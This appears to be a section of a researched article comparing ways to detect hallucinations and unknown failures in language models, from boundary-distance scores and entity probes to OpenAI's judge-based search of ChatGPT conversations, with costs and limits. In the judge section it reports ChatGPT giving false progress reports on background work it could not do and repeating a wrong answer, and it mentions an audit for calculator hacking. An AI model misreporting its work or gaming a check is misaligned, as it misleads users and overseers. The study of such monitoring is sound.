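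A language model also works as a classifier, since it chooses one token from its vocabulary at each position. Every token $v$ has a list of weights $w_v$, and the most likely token $\hat{c}$ is the one whose weights give the largest product with the model's final activations $z$. (Some models also add a constant for each token, which doesn't change the idea.) The distance from $z$ to the boundary where another token $c$ would overtake $\hat{c}$ is

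$$D(z, c) = \frac{(w_{\hat{c}} - w_c)\cdot z}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}} - w_c \rVert}$$

Suppose the weights are $(1, 0)$ for "2019" and $(0, 1)$ for "2018". With $z = (3, 1)$, the model scores "2019" higher, and the distance to the boundary is 1.41. With $z = (2.1, 1.9)$, it still scores "2019" higher, but the distance is only 0.14, so a small change in the activations would have produced the other year. The detector averages this distance over the most likely alternatives, adjusts for the size of $z$, and averages again over the whole answer. It treats a low result as a sign of hallucination. The second method measures how closely the direction of $z$ matches that of the chosen token's weights.

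Neither method needs training or extra answers. On three reasoning tests, one on commonsense and two on mathematics, the boundary method had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76 with Llama 3.2 3B and 0.72 to 0.78 with Qwen2.5 7B. It beat perplexity by 0.03 to 0.11 and the best existing method in each test by 0.01 to 0.04. Liu and colleagues say the advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where answers are only a few tokens long.

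Like perplexity, both methods still need a threshold. Liu and colleagues measured AUROC within each dataset, which doesn't test whether one threshold works for all datasets. An experiment with related scores suggests this could be a serious problem. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B processed statements about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. One score, based on how widely the activations spread out, distinguished badly wrong products from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.92. When the researchers pooled the three subjects, the AUROC fell to 0.57. The typical score differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

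The same experiment is good evidence that an unusual output can be correct. Some of the test responses were correct answers to a different question from the one in the prompt. On the pooled data, two of the three scores separated these from ordinary correct answers with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96, far better than they detected wrong numbers (0.57 and 0.60). In the multiplication set, adding a word such as "probably" to a correct product made it almost perfectly distinguishable from ordinary correct answers. An operator might want to flag irrelevant answers, but flagging cautious correct ones would be harmful. The boundary method may have a similar weakness, because a model choosing between "begin" and "start" is also close to a boundary, even though both words are right.

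False outputs can also look ordinary. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) examined answers that people invented for questions they couldn't answer. Some answers kept the standard form of a technical description and changed only the facts. An embedding, which represents a text as a list of numbers, then changes very little because most of the words are the same. "The FDA approved the vaccine in 2018" is as ordinary a sentence as the true version with 2019. A model that has learned a popular myth well may also repeat it with activations far from any boundary.

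Yeats and colleagues found a partial remedy. They replaced each answer with six nearby numbers, computed the score for every version, and measured how far the original's score stood out from the others. On the pooled subjects, this raised the AUROC for small numerical errors from about 0.55 to between 0.89 and 0.96. The method needs plausible alternatives to the answer. These are easy to produce for a number, but it is much less clear what they would be for an invented clinical trial.

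### Probes for names, dates and citations

Another approach is to detect a narrower kind of error. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented "entities", such as names, dates and citations, in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, labelled each entity in the training answers as supported or not. A trained probe scores each token as the answering model writes it, and each entity gets the score of its highest-scoring token.

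The researchers tested a linear probe and a version that also adds LoRA adapters, which are small trainable components, to the model's layers. They trained both on about 25,000 answers, mostly long responses on many subjects, with the rest short answers to trivia questions. The training data did not include HealthBench, a set of medical questions, or MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Its last column shows the LoRA probe's recall at a threshold that flags 10% of correct items.

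| Test | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (new subject) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (new task) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes' performance did not drop on the medical questions. This was a fairly mild test, because the answers were still long texts full of entities and the training prompts already covered many fields. MATH is more demanding because its solutions contain no names or dates to check, and the errors are wrong results. The AUROC of 0.88 on MATH suggests that the probe learned more than the signs of an invented name. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, semantic entropy did as well on MATH as the linear probe (both 0.85).

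A change of answer length lowered scores more. Linear probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however many short examples they had. When probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones, the loss was under 0.05. A company that labels short answers because they are quick to check would get a weaker filter for the long answers its users probably read.

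Probes also worked on text by other models. When one model's probe scored another model's answers, AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the first model's own answers. All the probes were worse at detecting errors by larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise a larger model's correct statements.

Here too, a probe with a good AUROC can still be too unreliable for practical use. If 10% of the entities in a set of long answers are invented, only 44% of the flags are correct at 70% recall and a 10% false alarm rate. Obeso and colleagues also let the probe stop a model in the middle of an answer and replace the answer with "I don't know". Reducing hallucinations by a meaningful amount this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and they conclude that the method isn't reliable enough for production.

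Part of the gap may come from the labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities. It also labelled an entity as hallucinated when it couldn't find enough information, so a probe trained on these labels may learn to flag obscure but real names.

The narrow target leaves out errors about how real things are related, such as a brief that cites a real court decision for a ruling the court never made. Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, so the probes learned a little about them, but Obeso and colleagues list these errors as their method's main limitation. These errors also pass a simple lookup, so combining a lookup with this probe would still miss many of them.

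### Searching without a fixed list

SpikeScore and the probes score single answers. A company with access to its users' conversations can instead look for new patterns directly and build a filter once it knows about them. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), Hannah Sheahan of OpenAI describes a search that starts from how users react:

1. Reasoning models, called judges, read past ChatGPT conversations and look for places where the user's mood gets worse.
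2. For each one, a judge decides whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and quotes the evidence.
3. Models group the diagnoses by theme, without a list of expected failures.

In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not work in the background. When the user complained after waiting for hours, ChatGPT contradicted its earlier progress reports. The judge inferred from the contradiction that those reports were false, without needing a log. In another conversation, a user who had felt an earthquake asked where its centre was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources and named a different earthquake, then repeated the mistake each time the user objected. SpikeScore might well miss such an error, because the answer never changed.

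As a check, the judges compared conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and their groupings matched known differences between the models. This is encouraging, but Sheahan reports no test in which researchers hid an unfamiliar failure among the conversations and measured whether the judges found it. In a separate test on labelled examples, GPT-5 was better than the older o3 and o1 at finding problems and avoiding false alarms.

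The main weakness is the starting point. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. That makes them a good place to look, but most violations may still be elsewhere. If mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they hold

$$\frac{2 \times 0.1}{2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9} \approx 18\%$$

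of all conversations with violations. The other 82% gave the judges no signal.

Users are especially likely to miss hallucinations, because they often ask about things they don't know. A user who receives an invented drug dose in a confident tone may thank the model and leave. Someone who files a brief with a made-up quotation may learn of it from the court weeks later and never return to the conversation. Sheahan reports that the judges found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed, but only in conversations that had drawn attention for some other reason. One was a possible romance scam, found because the user's draft messages to another person sounded distressed.

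OpenAI's audit for calculator hacking searched the model's output directly instead of relying on complaints, but it too could miss a plausible false fact.

### Costs and delays

The methods also differ in how long they take to run. Li and colleagues timed detectors on Llama 3.2 3B, using up to 100 questions from each of four datasets. Per 100 questions, perplexity and SAPLMA took about 5 seconds, asking the model to assess its own answer took 174 seconds, and semantic entropy, which uses five extra answers per question, took 444 seconds. SAR also uses five extra answers but is listed at 5 seconds, presumably because its run didn't count the time to generate them.

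SpikeScore was not in this comparison, but it needs 19 extra replies. Each reply depends on those before it, so they can't be generated at the same time, as semantic entropy's extra answers can. A user would have to wait for all 19, so SpikeScore is better suited to checking answers afterwards. The boundary method added about 2% to the time per token.

| Method | Extra work per answer | Access needed | Labelled examples | When it could catch a new pattern |
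|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | several more answers | text | for the threshold | the wrong answers vary |
| SpikeScore | 19 replies in sequence | activations | a small set from one subject | the model wavers later |
| Boundary method | about 2% more time | activations and output weights | for the threshold | the model is close to choosing other tokens |
| Entity probes | almost none | activations | thousands of answers checked on the web | the error resembles an invented entity |
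| Judges | a large model reads the conversation | users' conversations | none for the search | users react, and enough cases accumulate |

A business that rents a commercial model can't use several of these methods on it because it lacks the access they require. It could run an entity probe on a separate open model and feed it the finished answers, but it would then pay to process every answer twice. Adding LoRA adapters to the model that writes the answers changes that model, so the operator has to check that the answers haven't got worse. A penalty during training can keep this change very small while lowering AUROC only slightly.

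Labels pose a different difficulty, because nobody can label a pattern before finding it. TokenHD improved greatly on code after its makers added examples of code, but they already knew that code was missing. Suppose a company's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and a new pattern appears in one answer out of 35,000, about the lowest rate that OpenAI's study could reliably detect. The pattern occurs once every three and a half days. Collecting ten examples, perhaps enough for someone to recognise it, takes five weeks, and collecting 200 for training takes nearly two years. If users complain about only one case in ten, the first ten complaints take almost a year to arrive, and by then the company may well have switched to another model.
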